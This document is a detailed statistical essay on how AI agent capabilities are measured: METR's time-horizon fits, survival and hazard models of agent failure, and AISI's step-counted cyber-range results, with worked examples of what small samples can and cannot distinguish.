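The improvement on short tasks lowers the 50% horizon only because that horizon lies beyond the long tasks. If the model had passed 40% of the four-hour tasks instead of 60%, the same improvement would have raised the horizon from 2.1 hours to 2.6. METR has some tasks longer than 12 hours, but evidently too few to keep the fitted curve from shifting. Of the models it tested, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially shorter 50% horizon after the change.

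Failures on easy tasks have so much influence because the fit heavily penalizes failures that the curve rates as unlikely. If the curve gives a model a 99.9% chance of success and the model fails, the log-likelihood falls by 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a failure on a task with a 50% chance. One such failure on an easy task therefore counts as much as ten failures on tasks near the horizon, and the fit reduces the penalty by making the whole curve shallower.

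A new model that did at least as well as its predecessor on every task, and better on some, could still get a shorter 50% horizon. This makes the horizon awkward to use in a rule that depends on whether a new model is more capable than its predecessor.

A mistake in METR's own code had a similar effect. The code used *regularisation*, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. For each model, it maximised

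10L − β²,

where L is the weighted log-likelihood. The penalty favoured small values of β and so made every curve slightly too shallow. This lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. It also lowered 80% horizons generally. When METR in effect removed the penalty on 3 March 2026, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, although no model had attempted any task again.

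### Errors in human times

Uncertain human times also make the curve shallower. METR tried to correct for this with SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), a method that estimates what the curve would be without errors by adding more of them and tracking the effect. METR first estimated the size of the existing errors by comparing different people's times for the same task, and experts' estimates with measured times. It then added random errors of various sizes to the human times, 200 times for each size, and refitted the curve. Finally, it extrapolated the trend back to zero error.

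For Opus 4.6, the correction shortens the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours and 38 minutes. This implies that doubling the error variance would lengthen the horizon by 56% on average. In individual simulations, though, adding that much error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, so METR can't rule out any correction from 0% to 60%.

The table shows the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 in hours. The uncorrected figures for the last three curves are calculated from the percentage changes that METR reports.

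| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for errors in human times | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with a slope for each model | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, allowing for failures on easy tasks | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, with one slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

The largest estimate is 1.4 times the smallest before the correction and less than 1.2 times the smallest afterwards, so much of the disagreement between curves seems to come from how errors in human times affect each one. The estimate from the curve with one slope for all models changes by only 6%. That slope is fitted to every model's results, so errors in the longest tasks have less effect on the slope of the strongest model's curve.

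Adding tasks or fitting a better curve does not remove errors that push all the human times in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a LessWrong post, included the uncertainty in human times when calculating the horizons. Random errors widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's human times leave out failed attempts, and accounting for these raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

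### Why a shared slope ranks models by their pass rate

To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success rate on the missing family. The logistic curve with one shared slope made the best predictions on both of METR's measures of error. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

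The shared slope has a consequence for rankings that follows from the algebra. Let s be the share of attempts that model m passes on a task with human time t, and let w be the weight of that task. The predicted success rate is σ(β(ln hₘ − ln t)), with the same β for every model. To find the best value of hₘ, we set the derivative of the weighted log-likelihood to zero. For a logistic curve, this simplifies to

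Σ w s = Σ w σ(β(ln hₘ − ln t)),

where both sums run over all tasks. On the left is the model's weighted number of passes. The right side contains nothing specific to the model except its horizon, and it always increases with the horizon. If two models attempt the same tasks with the same weights, the one with the higher weighted pass rate must therefore have the longer horizon.

So in this version of the method, the horizon changes the units of the score but not the order of the models. Errors in the human times, however large, can't change the order either. If two models swap ranks by pass rate when evaluators repeat the test, they also swap ranks by horizon. The 80% horizon is now the 50% horizon multiplied by the same factor for every model, so it gives the same order.

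METR's usual method, which fits a separate slope for each model, can rank models differently than a shared slope would. Suppose one-minute and four-hour tasks have equal weight. Model D passes 95% of the short tasks and 60% of the long ones, and model E passes 99% and 56%. Both have an average pass rate of 77.5%, so a shared slope would give them the same horizon. With separate slopes, D's horizon is 9.6 hours and E's is 5.4. D is a little better at long tasks, but a difference of four percentage points there becomes a 1.8-fold difference in horizon. If models differ in how fast their success rates fall as tasks get longer, a shared slope hides this. In METR's data, though, the models' individual slopes are too uncertain to improve predictions.

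Changes in the time horizon can be roughly converted into changes in pass rate. Human time doubles nearly 17 times between one second and 30 hours, so if tasks were spread evenly over those doublings, each doubling of the horizon would correspond to about 6 percentage points of pass rate. A horizon known to within a factor of two either way would then be as uncertain as a pass rate known to within 6 points. When a model's horizon is close to 30 hours, a doubling corresponds to only about 3 points, because the test set lacks half of the tasks that would distinguish the model from a better one. The horizons of the strongest models would therefore become less precise even if their pass rates did not.

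The horizon has an advantage over the pass rate when models attempt different sets of tasks. If evaluators skip the easiest tasks for a strong model, its pass rate drops, but its horizon need not, because the fitted curve accounts for the tasks' lengths. This works only if a given human time corresponds to the same difficulty in both sets. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tested this with seven models that METR had measured on both its original tasks and the larger set of 2026. If the change of tasks had multiplied every horizon by the same constant, the logarithms of the new and old horizons would lie on a line with a slope of 1. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a model with twice another's horizon on the original tasks would have about 2.3 times its horizon on the new ones. The sample is small, but the slope stayed above 1.1 whichever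 model Costa left out.

### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, an October 2026 review by statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 models and 228 tasks. Their simpler alternative keeps the shared slope but replaces the logarithm of human time with a *spline*, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The only restriction is that longer tasks cannot be easier on average. The same spline converts human time into difficulty for every model.

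Their second alternative is an item-response model, which gives each task its own difficulty. This is the spline's value at the task's human time, plus a random amount for the task's family and another for the task itself. The model also allows repeated attempts at a task to have similar results, as GPT-5's did. Under METR's assumptions, about 60% of GPT-5's sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

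In both alternatives, difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but it rises fairly steadily below and above that range. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises by only 0.3 log-odds units between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that passes half of the two-minute tasks then only needs to pass 57% of them for its horizon to reach 30 minutes, fifteen times as long. Where difficulty rises steadily with a β of 0.9, a model has to go from passing half of the tasks at its old horizon to passing 89% of them for its horizon to grow tenfold. A tenfold increase in horizon can therefore reflect a small improvement or a large one. Horizons in the flat stretch are also unstable when the evaluation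 is repeated, because small changes in the results can move them a long way.

Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each from the other four. Both of their statistical models predicted better than the shared-slope curve on all twelve combinations of four error measures and three task weightings. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their horizon estimates moved outside METR's 95% intervals. For most individual AI models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The fits almost coincide for the strongest AI models, so the flat stretch affects comparisons with earlier systems more than comparisons among today's best.

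The spline does not affect the argument about rankings. With f(ln t) in place of β ln t, the equation still sets each model's weighted passes equal to a function that is the same for every model, so the models are still ranked by weighted pass rate. The item-response model estimates ability from the pattern of all the attempts, and its estimates are almost perfectly related to the logarithm of METR's published horizons (R² = 0.996). These ability estimates are more closely related to METR's horizons than the item-response model's own horizon estimates are. METR's numbers therefore seem to measure a general ability at these tasks very consistently, even where the conversion to hours is wrong.

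### Differences between tasks of the same length

Two tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used another item-response model to estimate this variation. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is about as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. For a task two standard deviations harder, the factor is roughly 23.

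Moss argued that this makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon could mean the length at which a model has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it passes 80% of attempts across all tasks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance on the average task of some length, but half of the tasks are harder by 3 log-odds units and half are easier by the same amount. It passes 17% of attempts at the hard tasks and 99% at the easy ones, or 58% overall. The easy tasks can't make up for the hard ones because their pass rate can be at most 20 points above 80%. At a 50% chance on the average task, the gains and losses cancel, so the two definitions agree.

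A METR researcher replied that METR's curve already accounts for unusually hard tasks, because it is fitted to all attempts at tasks of each length. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to say METR's figure describes a task of average difficulty, but they still disagreed about the horizon estimates. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's 80% horizon across all tasks was 5 minutes and METR's was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR used Moss's definition in his own statistical model, and his 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

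That statistician suspected that Moss had treated errors in human times as real differences in difficulty, since many of the times are only experts' guesses. This probably explains part of the gap. If a "one-hour task" really takes three hours, it will look unusually hard for its length. METR's own correction for these errors raises the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 9%. The claim that 80% horizons are ten times too long is therefore weakly supported, but the dispute shows that they depend heavily on the analysis. METR calls them "not fully independent estimates", because the same two numbers determine the horizon at every success rate.

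### The trend and the individual model

METR's main defence, in its January 2026 note, is that the most important number was the slope of the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, rather than any exact horizon. The tasks range over a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even a large error at one end has little effect on the slope. That range is a little over 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the longest tasks by a factor of two, it would have counted about one doubling too many, an error of 8%.

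Independent work supports this. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months for recent models, close to METR's own figure for that period. However, METR points out that most of its long tasks have only estimated times, so a consistent bias in those estimates would make recent progress look faster or slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would have the same kind of effect.

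Even if the past slope is stable, the forecast depends on the curve used to extend it. Moss fitted four growth curves, including steady exponential growth and accelerating growth, and all four matched the results about equally well. The 50% horizon reaches one month of human work in September 2028 on average with steady exponential growth, and in November 2027 with the simplest accelerating curve.

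But developers and regulators usually have to decide about one model, and they can't tell from a reliable long-run slope whether that model is past a threshold. METR says that the margins of error are "a bit smaller" for comparisons between models than for single models. Models tend to find the same tasks hard, so a sample of tasks that happens to be easy lengthens both horizons, and much of the error cancels when we divide one by the other.

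How much cancels depends on the correlation between the two errors. If each horizon has a 95% interval of a factor of two either way, the interval for their ratio is a factor of 2.7 either way with no correlation, 2 with a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.6 with a correlation of 0.8. "A bit smaller" therefore suggests a correlation somewhat above 0.5. Readers can't work out the ratio's uncertainty from METR's published intervals, because METR draws a new sample of tasks for each model. Evaluators comparing two models should draw the same tasks for both. Pass rates benefit from shared tasks in the same way, so the cancellation is no reason to prefer the horizon.

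METR adds that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A developer that has to show that a new model is at most negligibly better than an older one would need that kind of precision.

More long tasks would help most, since they would give the curve data to fit beyond the horizons of the strongest models. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the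 designs useful.

Human times are again hard to measure for longer tasks, because few people can spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If it flattens again there, a model's horizon could go from one week to several months with only a small improvement in its pass rate.

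## Survival models of success against task length

METR's logistic curve describes how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why. Survival models offer an explanation, in which the agent risks a fatal mistake throughout the task and succeeds if it finishes without making one. The event in these models is failure, and time is measured by how long the task takes a human.

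### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest version, in which an agent has the same risk of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/h),

where λ is the constant hazard and h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. A model with a horizon of two hours passes 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks.

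A constant hazard would arise if long tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work would then have only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord adds that this would suggest agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Under this model, h determines the horizon for every other success rate p:

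T(p) = h × ln p / ln 0.5.

If a model's success rate has a constant half-life as tasks get longer, its 80% horizon is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. Models therefore rank in the same order at every success rate, which isn't guaranteed when each model has its own slope. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a larger gap than the factor of 3.1 that a half-life implies.

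Ord judged that the exponential curve fitted METR's results about as well as the logistic one, with one parameter instead of two, but he called for a formal comparison. He also noted that the exponential curve did not fit the human results. People passed 50% of tasks about an hour and a half long. From this, a constant hazard predicts a 6% pass rate at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People might be better than models at correcting mistakes, or the curve might combine people of different ability.

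### Weibull fits

The Weibull curve adds a number, κ, for how the hazard changes:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) reports that κ was about 0.37 for people and significantly below 1 for every AI model, with most models near 0.6. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models.

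The table shows how much κ matters if the 50% horizon is two hours.

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success rate on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 | 18 minutes | 6 seconds | 20% |
| 0.37 | 6 minutes | Under 0.1 seconds | 31% |

With a lower κ, an agent does worse on short tasks and better on very long ones. Hamilton's results convinced Ord that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their hazard falls as a task goes on. He was less sure which curve was right. The Weibull curve fitted slightly worse than METR's and gave a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

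### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A pooled curve can't show that the hazard falls within a task, because its points come from different tasks. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. An agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 40% chance for each hour of a hard one. Both chances stay the same however long the task lasts.

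| Task length | Pass rate, easy tasks | Pass rate, hard tasks | Pass rate, all tasks | Apparent failure rate in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |

The last column is calculated by treating the pooled pass rates as one survival curve. For example, the rate drops from 65% to 48.5% between one and two hours, a loss of about a quarter. The apparent hazard falls because the agent fails nearly all the long hard tasks, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour pass rates has a κ of 0.66, within the range for leading AI models, even though no task in the example has a falling hazard.

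Demographers have long known about this effect. Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his first paper, where he wrote that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, averaging them makes the hazard appear to decline even if it is constant in every task.

### Which hazards fit a given curve

Zhao worked out how far this problem extends. In his model, the chance of success on a task is

p = e^(−Z(t/s)^k),

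where Z is how hard the task is compared with others of the same length, s sets the time scale, and k describes how the hazard changes within a task. As with κ, a k below 1 means a falling hazard and a k above 1 a rising one. The difference is that κ describes the pooled curve and k the individual task.

Variation in Z can make the pooled curve flatter than the curve for a single task, but never steeper. Zhao proved that a pooled Weibull curve with shape κ can come from single-task curves with any shape k of at least κ, but not from a smaller k. A κ of 0.6 therefore rules out only single-task hazards that fall faster than k = 0.6 implies, and hazards that fall more slowly, stay constant or rise all remain possible. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard but varied difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53.

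The same limit applies to METR's curve, with its slope β in place of κ. If β is above 1, only a rising hazard fits. β is above 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, so readers can check this from published horizons. METR's 80% horizons are usually a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, so the direction of the hazard usually can't be determined from the curve. More runs or more tasks would make the curve more precise but wouldn't determine the direction.

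### What a second run adds

Repeated runs can narrow down k, because they show how often an agent passes the same task twice, which the average pass rate does not. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is p². In Zhao's model, squaring p doubles the exponent, which has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long:

share of tasks of length t passed twice = S(2^(1/k) × t).

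With a constant hazard, passing a task twice is therefore as hard as passing one task that is twice as long. With a k of 2, it is as hard as passing one that is 1.4 times as long, and with a k of 0.5, one that is four times as long.

The easy and hard tasks above follow this rule. The agent passes both runs on 81% of the easy one-hour tasks and 16% of the hard ones, or 48.5% overall, which is also its single-run pass rate at two hours. If all one-hour tasks were equally hard and the hazard really fell, the agent would pass both runs 42% of the time. If it always passed the same 65% of one-hour tasks and always failed the rest, it would pass both runs 65% of the time.

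Zhao also proved a version that doesn't require the Weibull form. If the average hazard from the start of a task never increases as the task goes on, passing a task twice is at least as hard as passing a task of double the length once. If passing twice turns out to be easier, that is evidence against a hazard that is constant or always falling.

Different values of k can give similar results. For a model with a β of 0.8, the share of tasks passed twice at the 50% horizon is 33% if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. With two runs on each of 100 tasks near that length, the observed share would typically vary by about five percentage points by chance, so it takes many tasks to distinguish a slowly falling hazard (k = 0.8) from a constant one (k = 1).

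### What METR's repeated runs gave

Zhao applied the method to METR's public results, using tasks with at least two runs. He could analyse 33 AI models in version 1.0 of the data and 20 in version 1.1. No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 in any of his main analyses, so the data didn't clearly show a falling hazard for any of them. Zhao points out that this doesn't rule out a falling hazard.

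Some results suggest the opposite. This table shows how many of the models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely below 1, which points to a k above 1.

| Runs and tasks compared | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that people were timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

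For GPT-5 in version 1.0, the estimate of 1/k from different batches was 0.30, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54. Its 50% horizon in Zhao's fit was 121 minutes. If 1/k is 0.30, its 50% horizon for passing twice would be about 98 minutes, compared with about 60 minutes under a constant hazard.

The two versions share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. The results in version 1.1 also depend heavily on whether METR measured or estimated the human times. Across all the models Zhao could analyse, the median estimate of 1/k was 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. A result is not very stable if it disappears when analysts keep only the tasks with measured times, although dropping tasks also widens the intervals.

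A related analysis is consistent with the low values of 1/k. According to Zhao, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the horizon for passing four runs out of four was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter. However, he used the same data and was measuring reliability, not testing how hazards change.

### Assumptions the data cannot verify

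The method assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. Runs in the same batch may share a faulty server, or the model may give nearly the same answer each time. Either would make two runs agree more often and make the hazard appear to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs that METR had started at different times. This avoids problems confined to one batch, but not those that affect every batch.

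He also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, and that METR's decisions about which tasks to run again did not depend on difficulty in a way that changed with length. In one of his examples, evaluators repeat the harder long tasks more often, and the estimate of 1/k is 1.14 when the true value is 1. In another, they drop the tasks that every model passes or every model fails, as evaluators might do if they considered such tasks uninformative, and the estimate rises to 1.69.

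Random errors in human times probably work against Zhao's finding, because they usually make 1/k too large. His conclusion about the direction of the hazard also depends on METR's curve having the right shape for the pooled results. When he replaced it with a more flexible curve, all the intervals included 1.

Even if all these assumptions hold, k describes a hazard within a task only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. METR can't test it with its data because it never observes the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, a k above 1 means only that tasks get harder for the model faster than the time humans need for them grows.

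GPT-5's estimated 1/k is 0.30, so k is about 3.3. Taken literally, this means its hazard at the end of a task would be nearly five times as high as at the midpoint. But 1/k also approaches zero when a model always passes some tasks and always fails the others. Repeated runs of GPT-5 on the same task usually all passed or all failed, so fixed differences between tasks seem to explain the low estimate at least as well as a steep rise in risk during each task.

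### Recording when a run goes wrong

A record that an agent failed a four-hour task doesn't show when the agent made its fatal mistake. Evaluators therefore can't draw a Kaplan-Meier curve from pass-fail results on tasks of different lengths.

If researchers record the step at which the event happens, they can estimate the hazard at each step. Bogdanov and colleagues did this for their agents, which could stop early for a small reward. They used a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each step, so they didn't have to assume that the hazard followed a particular curve. Mixtures of agents are still a problem, because the agents more likely to quit leave first and the hazard among the rest falls.

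Evaluators also have to decide what counts as the event, because an error can occur long before the failure it causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 1,794 runs of coding agents, errors typically began early but showed symptoms late. It describes a model in which each step may introduce an error into a clean run, and a run with an error may recover or fail. If a clean run has a 3% chance of an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing at each step, the hazard of failure starts at zero. It then climbs towards 3% a step if the agent never recovers, but levels off at about 0.3% if the agent has a 50% chance of recovering at each step. In both cases the hazard rises even though the chance of an error in a clean run stays the same.

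The same review describes a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The failed edit may have made the next one harder, or the agent may have been working on a harder task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for programs that predict whether a run will fail, which can score well by recognising hard tasks without detecting that anything has gone wrong in the current run. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, early predictions are barely better than chance when the runs being compared are of the same task.

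### Experiments that vary the length of one task

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoided differences between tasks by making models repeat one operation. In one test, a model had to replace every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. Other tests used addition and a form of multiplication from quantum physics. The models had no tools, and an answer counted only if all of it was correct.

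If every step had the same independent chance of error, success would fall exponentially with task length. Hou and colleagues found that it fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task. A Weibull curve fit best on 14 of them, with a shape parameter above 1, which means the error rate rises with length. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro split the multiplication problems into two parts, which raised the length at which it succeeded half the time from about 80 to 136. Splitting would not help if the error rate were constant, because the model would still have to complete the same number of steps.

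These results rule out independent errors at a constant rate, but they don't show that the risk of error rises during an answer. Hou and colleagues scored only complete answers, so a model may have been more error-prone from the first letter of a long string. Their fitted formula makes the error rate depend on the total length.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) scored every turn of a task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. On each turn, the model received a word and added its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error left in the total did not itself count against later turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, got nearly every first turn right but completed 15 turns without error less than half the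 time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of an error-free run would have stayed above half until about turn 69.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more errors. Harder tasks might explain the pattern in the coding agent's failed edits, but they can't explain this further drop, because the researchers set the error rate.

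Larger models performed better on longer tasks, but they still made more errors after seeing errors. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this increase. Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task may therefore depend on the kind of model, and averaging across models could hide the difference.

The hazard of a first error can also differ between parts of one task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records. At each step, the model had to recognise repeated records, process the new one and increase a counter. Serval measured the hazard separately for each part, using 20 ledgers.

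The hazard for recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. The hazard for processing records stayed roughly level, although the data don't exclude a doubling, and the counter never failed in 8,000 steps. The increase for repeated records was partly due to the test itself, because repeats from 150 or more steps earlier could appear only late in the ledger. As the run went on, the model did not miss repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier more often, but it wrongly reported new records as repeats much more often.

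The counter worked only under favourable conditions. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the counter failed in all 20 ledgers. In another experiment, he added 10 to the counter in the model's own history, and the model continued from the wrong number every time. Repeating the correct count before each later record fixed the error within two steps. A model's hazard therefore also depends on the software that manages the agent's context.

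All three experiments used artificial tasks in which the researchers knew the right answer at every step, and none measured task length by the time a person would need. Real tasks allow different routes and give agents chances to undo mistakes. Zhao suggests testing agents on progressively longer parts of the same task, with repeated runs of each part. In the simulated company network, evaluators could also start some runs at the sixth step with a clean history. If those agents completed the last three steps more often than agents that had worked through the first five, that would suggest the earlier work had made failure more likely. The evaluators would have to use the same networks for both groups and adjust for selection, because only the more successful runs reach the sixth step on their own.

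## Cyber tests that count steps and vary the budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs real tests similar to the invented company network in the earlier examples. Its larger cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and divides an attack into 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. The smaller one, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system and has 7 steps. An agent's score is the number of steps it completes within its token budget. The agent learns whether it has finished, but not how many steps it has completed. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that AISI can't say for sure whether a model that succeeds could attack a well-defended system, because nobody defends either network and security alerts have no consequences.

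*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. AISI has since tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It reported the results for GPT-5.5 and a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates to May 2026.

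These are the results for The Last Ones. Dashes mark averages for which AISI's text gives no number.

| Model | Released or reported | Average steps, 10M tokens | Average steps, 100M tokens | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | Not run | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 9.8 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | — | 22 | 3 of 10 |
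| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | — | — | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | — | — | 6 of 10 |

Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the average number of steps completed by up to 59%. Adding 59% to 9.8 steps gives 15.6, which rounds to the 16 steps AISI later reported for Opus 4.6, so that model probably had the largest gain.

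On Cooling Tower, the best models of early 2026 averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run got past the third. The first Mythos checkpoint didn't finish it either. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure didn't necessarily mean it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. When steps come in a fixed order, a low count can hide skills the agent never had a chance to use. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

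### What ten runs can separate

Ten runs per model give very imprecise pass rates. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if two models had the same success rate. The two-sided P value is 0.21 for Opus 4.6 (0 of 10) and the first Mythos checkpoint (3 of 10), and 0.37 for the first and newer Mythos checkpoints (3 and 6 of 10). Neither is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The P value for Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint is 0.01, which is below the threshold.

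If evaluators run each model ten times, a model has to finish at least five times to differ significantly from one that never finishes. A model with a true success rate of 30% would do so only 15% of the time. Running each model twenty times would raise that chance to 76%. Evaluators would need more than 40 runs of each model to have a similar chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one.

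AISI describes the newer checkpoint as stronger at cyber tasks than the older one. The Cooling Tower results support this, but 6 completions versus 3 on The Last Ones would be weak evidence on their own.

Step counts clearly help with weaker models. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 both have a pass rate of zero, but Opus 4.6 completes about eight more steps on average. With ten runs per model, an ordinary t-test would find that gap significant unless runs of the same model typically differed from their average by more than about 8.6 steps. GPT-4o averages only 1.7 steps, so its runs could hardly vary that much. According to the theory, partial progress should be most informative in this situation.

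The comparison between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint is much less clear. Mythos averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, which leaves 124 for the other seven, an average of 17.7. The unfinished Mythos runs therefore averaged less than two steps more than the Opus 4.6 runs. Most of the six-step gap comes from the three complete runs, which are already reflected in the pass rate.

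Whether a gap of six steps is statistically significant depends on the spread between runs. AISI charts the lowest and highest run at each budget but gives no standard deviations in its text. Mythos averaged 22 steps, with three of its ten runs reaching 32, so its standard deviation must be at least 6.9 steps, even if the other seven runs all stopped at the same point. In that case, a t-test would find the gap significant if the standard deviation for Opus 4.6 were below about 5.8. If those seven runs had a standard deviation of four steps, the limit would drop to 4.8. Step counts probably separate the two models better than full completions (0 of 10 and 3 of 10) do, but perhaps not by much.

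The bands in AISI's chart can mislead readers about how much the runs varied. They span the lowest to the highest result, and that distance tends to grow with the number of runs. For a normal distribution, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs, 3.1 with 10 and 3.5 with 15. AISI ran Sonnet 4.5 and two other models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million. Their bands would therefore tend to narrow at 10 million tokens even if the runs were as varied as before. The number of steps completed in each run would be more useful than the bands.

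### Twenty-two steps and six hours

The average step count also weights all steps equally. The best run in the study by Folkerts and colleagues completed 22 of 32 steps, or 69%. Folkerts and colleagues estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. The first 22 steps would therefore take an expert about 16 minutes each on average, and the last ten about 48 minutes.

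AISI's later posts put the whole range at 20 hours instead of 14, but don't break the new total down by step. If the first 22 steps still take six hours, the best run covered only 30% of the human time.

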